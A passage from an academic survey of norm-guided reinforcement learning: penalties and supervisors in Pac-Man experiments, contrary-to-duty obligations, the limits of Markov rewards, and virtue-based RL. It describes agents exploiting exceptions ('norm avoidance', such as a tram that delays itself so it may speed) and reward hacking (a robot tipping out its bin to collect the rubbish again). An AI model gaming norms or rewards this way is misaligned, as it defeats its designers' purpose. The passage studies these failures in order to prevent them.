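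When the supervisor was the only safeguard, it eliminated ghost-eating but cut the average score to 25. The agent had learned a policy that relied on eating the ghost, and it had no good alternative when the supervisor blocked that move. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that reaches the edge of private land before learning that it may not enter, and then has to turn back. A car that had learned the rule in training would have taken another road from the start.

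With penalties alone, even the agent that put ethics strictly first ate one ghost in every seven games. A permitted move was nearly always available, so the norms were not the cause. When the supervisor blocked forbidden moves, the penalised agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, when it collided with the ghost just as it ate the power pellet. The other breaches, made without the supervisor, came from imperfect learning, and a larger penalty would not necessarily have prevented them.

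### The larger maze

The second maze had a blue ghost and an orange ghost. It had too many states for the agent to store a value for each one, so the agent estimated values from a few features of its surroundings, such as the number of ghosts within one step. The agent trained for 300 games and played 1,000 test games.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
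|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties, no supervisor | 90.8% | 1545.91 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| Penalties only | 91.9% | 1228.40 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Supervisor only | 91.1% | 1216.41 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| Penalties and supervisor | 90.4% | 1204.47 | 0 | 0.021 |

Compliance lowered the score more here, by over 300 points per game, and the penalties still prevented 98% of the ghost-eating. Neufeld concludes that penalties worked better than the supervisor because Pac-Man can get trapped between two scared ghosts and have to eat one. A supervisor that blocks one move at a time cannot steer Pac-Man away from the trap in advance, but a penalised agent can learn to avoid it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a difference between 34 and 43 ghosts eaten in 1,000 games, which could easily be chance.

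These results are for the agent that adds the two returns. The agent that put ethics strictly first stayed at its starting point for the whole game, where it could not break any norm. When an agent's values are only estimates, moving may look slightly riskier than standing still, and under a strict priority even a slight difference is enough to keep the agent from moving.

### An exception that the agent could not see

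Neufeld then gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost. In the small maze, the penalised agents went back to behaving exactly like the unpenalised one. In the larger maze, where the permission did not cover the orange ghost, the penalised agent ignored it:

| Agent | Features | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | Number of nearby ghosts | 0.018 | 0.017 |
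| Supervisor only | Number of nearby ghosts | 0.831 | 0 |
| Penalties only | Nearby ghosts by colour | 0.813 | 0.020 |

The theorem prover had access to the ghosts' colours and assigned the penalties correctly. But the agent's features gave only the number of nearby ghosts, so the agent could not tell a permitted ghost from a forbidden one and avoided both. It learned to use the permission once Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour.

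This is a form of partial observability, because the penalty depended on a fact that the agent could not see. A correct penalty therefore produced the wrong behaviour, although here it only made Pac-Man too cautious. If the forbidden ghosts had been rare, an agent with the same features and a moderate weight might have eaten every ghost it met. Neufeld points out that finding the right features requires comparing the norms with the environment by hand, which may not be feasible in complex settings.

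### Duties that arise from a breach

Some norms specify what an agent must do after it has broken another norm. These norms, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, are common in law. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives an example in which one party's breach creates a duty for another. If a body designated by a national authority under the Act fails to meet its obligations, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

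Norm-guided reinforcement learning cannot handle even a simple case with one agent. Suppose a delivery robot must stop at a crossing and, if it does not stop, must sound its horn. Most people would rank stopping best, driving on with the horn second, and driving on silently worst.

The first problem is that the program describes the state without the robot's chosen action, so the condition "if it does not stop" never applies. Neufeld notes that the designer can fix this by adding the action to the facts. The more serious problem is that stopping is obligatory and the robot can take only one action at a time, so the prover derives that both ways of driving on are forbidden. The rules about taking one action at a time are strict and override the defeasible duty to sound the horn. Driving on with the horn and driving on silently therefore incur the same penalty.

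Suppose that driving on silently has a task reward of 4, that sounding the horn reduces this to 3, and that stopping has a task reward of 0. The table compares a flat penalty of 10 with a penalty of 5 for each norm the robot breaks:

| Action | Task reward | Total with flat penalty | Total with penalty per norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive on with horn | 3 | −7 | −2 |
| Drive on silently | 4 | −6 | −6 |

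The robot stops under either scheme, but if its brakes fail, the flat penalty makes driving on silently the better choice. Raising the penalty makes no difference, because it lowers both totals equally. Driving on silently also still scores higher by 1 if the robot is unsure whether the duty to stop applies. If it gives the duty a probability b of applying, it subtracts 10b from both totals.

Penalizing each broken norm separately fixes the ranking, because driving on silently breaks two norms and driving on while sounding the horn breaks one. Neufeld suggested grading penalties by how much of the normative system an action breaks, but left open whether an agent could learn from them. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) later proposed violation counting to handle contrary-to-duty obligations and conflicts between norms.

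Graded penalties bring back the problem of size, because the gap between two penalties has to exceed what the agent gains by choosing the worse action. If sounding the horn reduced the task reward by 6 instead of 1, the totals would be −7 with the horn and −6 without it, and the robot would drive on silently again. Counting broken norms also treats trivial and serious norms as equally important, and it makes the penalty depend on how the designer writes the norms. If the designer replaced "sound the horn" with "sound the horn and flash the lights" and wrote it as two norms, driving on silently would break three norms instead of two.

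Designers must also choose whether to penalise neglect of the second duty or reward its fulfilment. A reward for apologising can lead a robot to wake people so that it can apologise, whereas a penalty for failing to apologise gives it no reason to wake anyone. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, chose to penalise violations rather than reward compliance. They adapted the restraining bolt, a technique from safe reinforcement learning, and their case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that extend over time.

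Their bolts still needed weights, which the designer had to find by trial and error. This made it hard to enforce norms of different rank, and any change to the norms meant retraining the agent. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore made each norm a separate objective in a follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*.

### Norm avoidance

Exceptions create a further problem because an agent may be able to trigger them. Neufeld's program imposes no penalty for breaking a norm that a stronger norm overrides. This seems right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. But Neufeld suggests that if the agent's own actions caused the conflict between the norms, a penalty might be appropriate whatever the agent does next.

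In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this kind of behaviour norm avoidance. The agent formally adheres to a norm but gets round its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. In one example, a tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is running late. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds to make up the time.

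Suppose the tram gets a reward of 10 for leaving on time and 14 for waiting and then speeding. Speeding while on schedule incurs a penalty P. The tram still gets 14 however large P is, because it is always late by the time it speeds.

Pac-Man can do something similar in a variant of the game where it must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost right next to it in self-defence. Since eating ghosts earns points, the exception gives Pac-Man a reason to approach orange ghosts. Alcaraz also gives the human example of dog adoptions rising during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which observers attributed partly to people wanting an excuse to go outside.

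Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent optimises an imperfect proxy for the true reward and does badly on the true reward. A cleaning robot that tips out its bin so that it can collect the rubbish again is reward hacking, because it has not done its job. The tram is avoiding a norm, because it carries its passengers but in a way that the norm was meant to prevent. The two problems can occur separately or together. They are hard to distinguish when the penalty is part of the reward, because the tram then gets a high reward by exploiting a gap between the penalty and the designer's purpose.

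### When an exception is a fair excuse

An agent that benefits from an exception has not always done something wrong. Alcaraz says that a norm is "defeated" when an exception suspends it. Doing what a defeated norm forbids is non-compliant but is not a violation. It counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has an excuse, and the definition describes two:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no fully compliant way to reach its goal.
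- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

The formal wording requires both excuses, but Alcaraz's own test cases accept either one.

To apply this definition, the agent has to know whether it was responsible for defeating the norm. Alcaraz counts it as responsible if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. The agent learns separate estimates for violations, defeats, non-compliance, goals and reward, and then ranks them. The thesis compares three rankings:

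- **Lex** first minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** also tries to reach as many goals as possible, and to do so with as little non-compliance as possible, before it considers reward.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C but excuses the agent if it defeated the norm while pursuing another goal in a compliant way.

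Alcaraz tested these rankings and a policy that only maximised reward in six small worlds. The table shows which of them behaved correctly:

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked; it is, and there is no other route | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
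| An energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared pool | Use the optimal amount and do not buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but using less lets it share energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but serving extra passengers at a busy stop is also a goal | Wait, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

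Lex-O succeeded in all six cases, but Alcaraz designed both the rankings and the tests around one definition of norm avoidance. The tests show that an agent can implement this definition, but not whether it captures what people find objectionable.

The two energy examples show that whether a behaviour counts as norm avoidance depends on which goals the designer lists. In both, the system uses less energy than it could and then buys from the national grid. This is acceptable in the example where the designer has listed sharing with neighbours as a goal, and norm avoidance in the other. Listing many goals therefore lets many such behaviours count as acceptable. Alcaraz acknowledges that people may disagree about the case with neighbours and recommends Lex-C to those who do.

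All six worlds are also deterministic, so they don't reveal a problem with the definition of responsibility. In a world with chance events, a tram that took a route with a 3% risk of delay instead of one with a 2% risk would count as responsible for being late, even if it had a good reason for its choice. Alcaraz notes that the definition also doesn't cover agents that work together to defeat each other's norms.

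### Keeping obligations outside the reward

Another approach is to leave the reward unchanged and check the agent's policy against a separately stated obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, illustrate this with a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in another direction otherwise. The shortest route passes a playground, so the drone also has an obligation to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

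In their logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever its optimal policy guarantees. A program can check for an obligation by finding the optimal policy, removing every action the policy does not use, and calculating whether the required probability holds in the remaining model. The check took at most about 25 seconds on a model with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. Designers can use it to find out whether the reward already leads to the intended behaviour.

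If it does not, a second algorithm changes the policy without changing the reward, by adjusting the probability of each action in each state. While the drone's chance of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, the algorithm makes the changes that raise this chance fastest. Once the chance is above 0.75, it makes the changes that raise the expected reward fastest.

The policy with the highest reward was worth 142 and almost always took the drone's cargo over the playground. Alternating between the two kinds of change produced a policy worth nearly 120 that avoided the playground about 75% of the time. Averaging them at every step produced a policy worth slightly less than 110 that almost always avoided it. With the alternating method, the drone therefore takes as much risk as the obligation allows, as the car with a tolerance for neglected duties did. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the threshold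 should be based on an analysis of how much risk the people affected are willing to accept.

They also tested a shield, which blocks forbidden actions much as Neufeld's supervisor does, in 24 randomly generated grid worlds. The agent had to avoid coins with probability above 0.75, even though collecting them earned a reward. An agent that trained with the shield but learned only from its reward never learned to avoid the coins. Without the shield, its average chance of meeting the obligation would have been below 0.2.

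The same logic can express the kind of duty that the theorem prover could not handle. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas put a high reward on a checkpoint, which gave the drone a duty to go there. They then forced it north, away from the checkpoint, and confirmed that it now had a duty to return to the start and try again. Duties in this logic come from the optimal policy, so the test confirms that returning was already optimal under the reward. If flying on had been optimal, the check would have failed, and the designer would have had to change the reward or the policy.

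Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead enforce an obligation throughout the search for a policy. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the obligation, then goes through the states one by one and switches to a higher-return action only if the probability of meeting the obligation stays high enough. They prove that the algorithm always stops, that its final policy meets the obligation, and that no single permitted switch can improve that policy.

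The algorithm can miss a better policy if reaching it takes several changes at once. In one test, a robot on a grid had to reach a particular cell with probability at least 0.3. The algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best policy that met the obligation was worth 78.71. Accepting some random switches helped it move past such policies. In a harder test, the robot had to reach its goal without first entering a hazard. With the best setting, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs.

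Makarova and Abbas assume that the agent can see the full state, and leave partially observable problems to future work. The algorithm goes through every state and compares the actions available there. In a POMDP it would have to go through beliefs instead, and there are infinitely many.

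## Norms that a reward on the current state cannot express

The penalties in the Pac-Man experiments depended only on the current state and the agent's action. Many norms also depend on past events, such as whether someone invited the robot in or which side of the corridor it used last time. If the reward function doesn't take those facts as input, changing the size of the penalty won't make it encode the norm.

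Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied what such rewards can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows how she wants a learning agent, Bob, to behave but can tell him only through Markov rewards, which take no account of anything before the current step. Alice can describe what she wants in three ways:

| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | When a reward expresses it |
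|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are acceptable | Those policies are optimal and no others are |
| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than, worse than or as good as which others | Their expected returns follow the same order |
| Ordering of trajectories | The same, for sequences of states and actions of a fixed length | The discounted rewards along the sequences follow the same order |

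The orderings may leave some pairs unranked. They can also rank one breach above another, so they suit contrary-to-duty obligations better than a set of acceptable policies does. The main theorem is that for each kind of task, there are environments in which no Markov reward can express some task of that kind.

### Always pass on the same side

One example is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller case shows why a reward on the current state cannot express this. Suppose a robot passes a person at each of two places in a corridor and can pass on the left or the right. Its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. The norm is "always pass on the same side", so that people know what to expect.

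Write LR for the policy of passing on the left at the first place and on the right at the second. The acceptable policies are LL and RR. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the two places and d is the discount on the second, the returns are

V(LL) = r₁(L) + d × r₂(L)

V(RR) = r₁(R) + d × r₂(R)

V(LR) = r₁(L) + d × r₂(R)

V(RL) = r₁(R) + d × r₂(L)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

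V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

Suppose LL and RR are both optimal, with a return of M. The left side is then 2M. Neither LR nor RL can return more than M, so both must return exactly M, and every policy is optimal. The table shows three attempts, each with a reward of 1 and no discounting:

| Rewarded choices | LL | RR | LR | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at both places | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left at the first place, right at the second | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
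| Either side at both places | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. This makes some norms expressible, such as "pass on the left at least once". That norm allows LL, LR and RL, and a reward of 1 for each pass on the left gives all three a higher return than RR. The same-side norm still can't be expressed, because if LL and RR each returned more than LR and RL, their returns would add up to more than those of LR and RL, which contradicts the equation.

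The designer could choose a side and reward the robot for keeping left, but that is a different norm, and it would be a bad one in a building where everyone keeps right.

A better repair is to add the robot's first choice to the state. The second place then becomes two states, one for a robot that first passed on the left and one for a robot that first passed on the right. The designer can penalise a right pass in the first state and a left pass in the second. With a penalty of 1 and no discounting, consistent behaviour has a return of 0 and inconsistent behaviour has a return of −1. The designer must still make the penalty large enough. If switching sides gained the robot 3, for example, the penalty would have to exceed 3.

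The robot needs to remember its first choice too. Suppose only the designer remembers it, and the robot is still picking its first side at random. At the second place, left and right each incur the penalty half the time, so the rewards there favour neither. The robot could still comply by always choosing the same side, but the penalties would not guide it towards consistency until its first choice had become predictable.

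### Finding a reward when one exists

For an environment with finitely many states, Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that there is none. The one for acceptable policies has four steps:

1. It calculates how often each acceptable policy reaches each situation that the reward can distinguish, with later visits counting for less.
2. It does the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
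3. It looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return, and every policy from step 2 a return at least ε lower. It makes ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is above zero, it outputs the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses the task.

Returns are weighted sums of rewards, so step 3 is a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers can solve efficiently. In the corridor, step 2 finds LR and RL. Both must return at least ε less than the acceptable policies, which gives

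V(LR) + V(RL) + 2ε ≤ V(LL) + V(RR)

The two sides are equal without the 2ε, so ε cannot be above zero and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

The efficiency depends on letting the rewards take any value. If Alice has to choose them from a fixed list, such as 0 and one standard penalty, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

One experiment tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the looser standard, and sets were less often expressible when their policies differed more from one another. The failures therefore also occur outside examples constructed to demonstrate them, although a random set of policies is not a typical norm.

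In another experiment, an agent crossed a small grid with a goal and a fire, and slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Two very cautious policies counted as acceptable. Under both, the agent moved in a safe direction when it was next to the fire and relied on a slip to make progress. With rewards from the algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

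This comparison favours the algorithm, because Alice had to supply the acceptable policies and a full model of the environment. A designer with that much knowledge hardly needs the agent to learn. The method is more useful for checking whether a reward can express a norm before anyone spends time adjusting penalties.

### Reward machines

Adding memory by hand is laborious if a norm refers to several past events. A reward machine, as described in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), tracks these events in a standard form. It has a finite number of states and moves from one to another when certain events occur. The reward depends on the machine's state as well as on what the agent does.

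In their example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot gets the coffee. In the second state, reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward.

A machine can also express "enter only if you were invited". It starts in the state *not invited* and moves to *invited* when someone invites the robot in. Entering incurs a penalty only in the *not invited* state. The same-side norm needs three states: *no choice yet*, *left first* and *right first*.

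Rewards from such a machine depend on the past, but they are Markov in the combined state of the environment and the machine, so standard learning algorithms work if the agent tracks both. A machine with one state can express any Markov reward, and a larger one can distinguish any finite set of patterns in the past that regular expressions can describe. With enough states, a machine can express "no more than three visits a night". Because no machine can count indefinitely, none can express "hand back as many keys as you have borrowed" if the number of keys has no upper limit.

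A reward machine's memory can also help an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) notes that the latest observation may not be enough to predict what comes next, but is enough when combined with the machine's state.

### When the agent missed the event

Suppose the invitation arrived while the robot was charging, and the robot missed it. The penalty depends on whether there was an invitation, so the robot does not know which state the reward machine is in. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state includes the machine's state. The robot therefore needs a belief about whether it was invited, just as it needed one about whether anyone was asleep.

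They compared three ways to form that belief. The simplest treats the most likely reading of each event as certain. In one test, an agent drove along a road to collect a package and received a delayed penalty if it ran a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so the agent could not see the light when it reversed into the junction. Agents that used the simplest method often reversed through red lights to save time. The penalty was correct, but the method could not represent the possibility that the light was red.

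The second method assigns probabilities to events but treats each reading as independent evidence. A mining robot believed with probability 0.3 that a certain cell contained gold. If it dug there k times, its belief that it had found gold became

1 − 0.7ᵏ

The robot's belief that the cell contains gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and about 0.92 after seven. It should stay at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. The robot dug in the same place repeatedly to raise its belief. In a third environment, a cleaning agent often stayed in the hall without entering the kitchen, because the small chance that each chore was already done appeared to grow with every step. Similarly, a robot that replayed one muffled message could become confident that it had been invited.

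The third method trains a model to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings are linked. It performed about as well as an agent that always knew which events had occurred. But its training data included 2,000 runs in each of the larger environments, labelled with the true events and machine states. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn. This is a serious limitation for norms, because the most important breaches ought to be rare.

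A system can also learn the reward machine when event detection is unreliable. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a method that proposes a new machine whenever a run contradicts the current one. Agents with learned machines did about as well as agents with handwritten ones. The method learns from whether runs end in success, failure or neither, so someone still has to define breaches of the norm as failures.

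### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Memory cannot fix every failure. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the exact conditions a designer's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to represent them. Sutton's hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward.

They start with preferences over gambles, where the possible outcomes are whole histories of what happens. They then list five conditions, or axioms:

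- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
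- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

A Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five hold. The utility u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The first four axioms, which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, are enough to guarantee that every whole history has a utility. The designer could then reward each step by how much it changes that utility, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far unless the fifth axiom also holds.

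The same-side norm breaks the fifth axiom. According to the formula, a robot that has passed on the left prefers the left over the right next time by γ(L) × [u(L) − u(R)]. If it has passed on the right, the difference is γ(R) × [u(L) − u(R)]. The norm requires the first to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because neither γ can be negative.

The norm is not irrational, though. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and bases rewards on those observations. If the designer's record distinguishes "left after left" from "left after right", the two count as different steps and the conflict disappears.

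### Norms that must never give way to gain

Some norms seem to take absolute priority, so that no gain justifies any risk of breaking them. These norms violate continuity, and extra memory doesn't help. The robot outside the bedroom could take the shortcut and wake nobody (A), go round (B), or take the shortcut and wake someone (C). Continuity requires some probability p at which a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B.

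If not waking people has absolute priority, no probability p of taking the shortcut without waking anyone makes the gamble exactly as good as going round. Going round is better whenever p is below 1, because the robot might wake someone, and the shortcut is better when p = 1. With a finite penalty P, however large, the two options are equally good when the risk of waking someone is 4/P.

An infinite penalty would not solve the problem. A plan with a 1% risk of waking someone and a plan with a 90% risk would both have an expected return of minus infinity, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

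Arguably, continuity is right and absolute priority is a mistake. People who drive to a shop to save a little money accept a tiny risk of hitting a pedestrian, and few of us condemn them. An agent that gives strict priority to avoiding harm may end up doing nothing, as the Public Civility Game's method showed when harm was only possible. Opponents can reply that continuity assumes harm and gain share a common scale, which is the point in dispute. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to allow utilities with several dimensions.

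Hard constraints can also conflict with independence. Suppose a plan may carry at most a 10% risk of harm. A plan with a 12% risk and a gain of 4 is then worse than doing nothing. But if a fair coin decides whether the agent follows that plan or does nothing, the risk is 6% and the expected gain is 2, which is better than doing nothing. Mixing both options equally with doing nothing has reversed the preference between them, which independence forbids.

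### When a large finite penalty is enough

The designer may not need a reward that represents every preference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the current state. To do this, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy chooses in each state and 0 for every other action.

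A finite penalty can therefore be enough even for a norm with absolute priority. If breaking the norm always gains the agent at most G and raises the probability of harm by at least δ, any penalty above G/δ makes compliance the better choice. But if the added risk can be arbitrarily small, no single penalty is large enough for every belief, as with the ethical weight in the Public Civility Game.

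Skalse and Abate think a reward should rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy. By this standard, a single Markov reward can express a combination of several objectives only if the combination is a weighted sum. It cannot express a strict priority among objectives except in trivial cases, such as when the objectives always agree.

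For example, suppose one half-trained robot wakes someone in 10% of runs and earns no task reward, while another wakes someone in 10.01% of runs and earns 4. Strict priority ranks the first robot higher, but the penalty for waking someone must exceed 40,000 to produce that ranking. As the two rates get closer, the required penalty grows without limit. But it isn't obvious that a designer should want the first robot, so this failure is less troubling than the one in the corridor.

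### Repeated harm and lost options

Skalse and Abate's results cover two other kinds of task, one of which is risk aversion. A designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference by rescaling the total so that further gains count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot do this when the discount factor is at least 0.5, because if two rewards then rank all possible trajectories in the same order, one return is a constant plus a positive multiple of the other.

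The result also affects norms about repeated harm. A designer may think that waking ten people in one night is more than ten times as bad as waking one, but a Markov reward gives the same penalty for each. The designer can fix this by recording in the state how many people the robot has woken. The penalties can then be 1 for the first, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and so on. Without discounting, the total penalty for waking n people is n², so waking ten gives a penalty of 100.

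The other kind of norm concerns what is possible rather than what happens. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". An ethical example is "never block the only way out of an occupied room". A robot that blocks the exit breaches this norm even if nobody tries to leave.

For any one building, the designer can list the states in which someone would have no way out and penalise them, but the list will be wrong for a different building. In general, each modal task has a suitable reward in each environment, but no single reward works in all environments unless the task is modal in name only. Abel and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary tasks, some of which can be expressed with a different reward in each of several environments but not with one reward for all of them.

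A designer with a floor plan could use a program to find the blocked exits instead of listing them by hand. But a robot in an unfamiliar building may not know whether there is another door, so it would have to act on its belief about the layout.

### Is reward enough?

Silver and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this claim from the hypothesis they examine. An agent might develop every ability we call intelligent by maximising a reward, even one that misrepresents a norm. The claim about intelligence could therefore be true despite the counterexamples, but that would not mean rewards can express norms.

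A defender of reward can answer many of the counterexamples by adding information to the state. This works for passing on the same side, invitations and repeated disturbances, as long as someone knows in advance what to record. For absolute priority, the defender has to argue instead that preferences that violate the axioms are not coherent goals. That is harder to accept, because many people believe some acts are wrong whatever the gain.

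Completeness is also open to doubt. Someone may have no settled preference between justice and mercy, which is different from thinking them equally good. A reward must either rank the two or treat them as equal. Bowling and colleagues conclude only that the hypothesis holds for purposes that satisfy the axioms.

### Following a norm or paying a price

Even if a reward makes compliance optimal, the agent may not be following a norm. A driver who parks illegally whenever a meeting is worth more than the fine treats the fine as a price, while a driver who respects the rule doesn't make that comparison. The robot with a penalty of 20 resembles the first driver, because it enters the bedroom whenever the risk of waking someone is below 4/20.

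The distinction matters if the gain changes, or if someone asks the robot to justify what it did, even though a trained policy is also only a rule for choosing actions and need not represent the penalty. It arguably makes no difference to the person asleep.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) draws on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what standards such as morality and self-interest have in common. It treats these two as separate domains because what is best for an agent's own interests may be morally wrong. If the reward represents the agent's interests, a high return makes a policy prudent. We need a separate moral reward function to judge whether the policy is moral.

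They therefore object to adding moral penalties to task rewards, because the total measures neither morality nor self-interest. They see no principled basis for calling behaviour moral because it maximises that total. Their example is an earlier Pac-Man agent by Noothigattu and colleagues, which learned from demonstrations to avoid ghosts. Its learned rewards mixed the game's points with the intended moral penalties.

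Cake or Death fares better because its reward is a moral standard, but Knoks and Slavkovik still regard the agent's moral behaviour as incidental, since the agent asks what is ethical only because asking has the highest expected reward. This objection seems weaker than the one about mixed rewards. If the reward measures only what is morally good, maximising its expected value is a reasonable way to act under moral uncertainty, though it is not compatible with every moral theory.

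They prefer several moral rewards that remain separate from the task. Separate rewards can represent different reasons for and against an action, which a single number hides. Telling someone the robot has woken that it maximised the reward does little to justify waking them. But they criticise later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for ranking moral values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

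Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that combining moral considerations into one number hides the trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit the measure. They also argue that rules handle ambiguous or changing situations poorly. They propose judging an agent by its dispositions, meaning stable habits such as honesty, and testing whether these persist when the rewards or the other agents around it change.

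One method they recommend is affinity-based reinforcement learning. The designer writes a policy that represents virtuous behaviour, and the agent maximises

E[R] − λL

Here E[R] is the expected reward, L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the virtuous ones, and λ is a weight. In a simple role-playing game, agents chose the honest action more often as λ increased.

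This formula still puts a price on departing from virtue. Suppose an agent makes one choice between honesty and a bribe worth g, and the virtuous policy is always honest. If the agent takes the bribe with probability x, it maximises gx − λx², so its best choice is

x = g ÷ 2λ

or 1 if that is smaller. With λ = 20, it takes a bribe of 4 one time in ten and a bribe of 40 every time. A fixed penalty of 20 would rule out the smaller bribe completely. The agent's disposition therefore gives way when the incentive is large enough, which is the failure that Ghasemi and Crowley want to avoid.

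They also propose filtering out actions that break non-negotiable rules before the agent weighs anything else. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not this filter, though the filter relies on the kind of rule that they consider brittle. They present this design as a concept and have not tested it. They leave open whether any of these methods can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that if none can, the problem may be standard reinforcement learning itself.

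## Penalties in text adventure games: Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI

Ghasemi and Crowley have not tested their filter, but an earlier experiment compared a penalty with a method similar to the filter. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) prepared 25 text adventure games for research on moral behaviour. They trained agents to play the games and tried two ways of discouraging immoral actions. One subtracted a small amount from the reward after each immoral action. The other, a form of policy shaping, made the agent very unlikely to choose such an action.

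The games come from Infocom, a leading publisher of the genre in the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open the door" and reads what happens. Solving puzzles earns points, which serve as the agent's reward.

### What the player cannot see

A text game is a POMDP because the program tracks far more than it prints. The state of an Infocom game includes the location of every object and character, but the observation is only a few lines about the current room and the result of the last command. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes text games in the same terms, with text as both observation and action. The Jiminy Cricket games have 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects between them, so the agent can see very little of the state at any time. By comparison, Al Nahian's three text worlds had 12 locations.

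Whether a command is wrong can depend on facts the agent can't see. "Take the purse" is theft if the purse belongs to someone else, and the owner may have appeared in the game's text many commands earlier or not at all. In these experiments, a neural network estimates the value of each command from the text it receives, without computing a belief about hidden facts, so a fact missing from that text can't affect the estimate.

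### Labelling the games

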